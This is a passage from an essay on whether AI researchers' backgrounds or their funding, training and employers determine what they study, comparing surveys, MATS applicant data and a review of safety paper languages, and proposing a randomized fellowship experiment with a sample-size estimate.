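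Gender balance can't explain much of this difference, because men made up 84% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample and 81% of the AI researchers in the other. The alignment researchers were mostly under 30 and came to the survey through LessWrong, while 71% of the AI researchers had doctorates, so age, education or community may have contributed. The simplest explanation is that people go into alignment research because they worry about losing control of AI.

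A comparison with the British public also suggests that composition has a limited effect. The public is far more varied than AI researchers in gender, class and education, yet when the two groups chose possible harms from similar lists, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three. However, 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. A more representative group of researchers might therefore worry about much the same harms but be less willing to accept them.

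A majority of the researchers agreed that "the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". They also clearly preferred public funding for healthcare and education to funding for military AI. Their dissatisfaction with industry's role suggests that researchers' own preferences don't fully determine what they study.

### Separating people from their circumstances

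A good test of the critics' claim would compare people with similar funding, training and employers, and record what they studied. The table shows how well the available evidence meets these conditions.

| Evidence | Actual research | Similar funding | Similar training | Similar employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages of safety papers (Yong and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interests of 719 MATS applicants | No | Mostly | No | Mostly |
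| Views of about 125 alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Worries of AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |

The MATS comparison comes closest to separating the effect of people's backgrounds from that of their circumstances, because all the applicants were applying to the same programme for the same stipend. But it doesn't account for their degrees, and it records only what they hoped to do. The review of languages covers finished research but not the researchers' backgrounds.

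Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Yong and colleagues could survey the researchers whose papers they reviewed about the languages they speak, then compare what those in the same laboratory publish on. If Korean speakers there published on Korean no more often than others did, the laboratory's priorities would be the more likely explanation for the dominance of English.

MATS could do something similar for gender with the records it already has from several cohorts, which include applications, the tracks people chose, mentors' evaluations, and alumni publications. For each fellow, it could compare the topic named on the application with the topic of the mentor's stream and of any papers written in the next two years. If men and women began with different interests but published on the same subjects, mentors and employers would probably influence the agenda more than the fellows' own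 preferences do.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Several fellowships could pool the applicants they accept and randomly assign half to study any AI safety problem they choose and half to join a mentor's existing project. Both groups would receive the same stipend and research budget. After two years, people who didn't know the researchers' names or backgrounds would sort everyone's work by topic.

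The organisers would then compare men and women, or people from different countries, within each half. They should make each comparison twice, once among everyone and once among people with similar degrees, because gender can also affect which degree people choose.

To reliably detect a difference as large as 50% of men and 35% of women choosing interpretability, such an experiment would need about 170 men and 170 women in the half with free choice. Only 77 women are known to have passed selection in four MATS cohorts, so the fellowships would have to pool their places for several years.

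Differences between groups might appear only among researchers who are free to choose their problems. In that case, recruiting more women or more researchers from Africa would do little to change what the field studies unless funders also paid them to work on problems they chose themselves.
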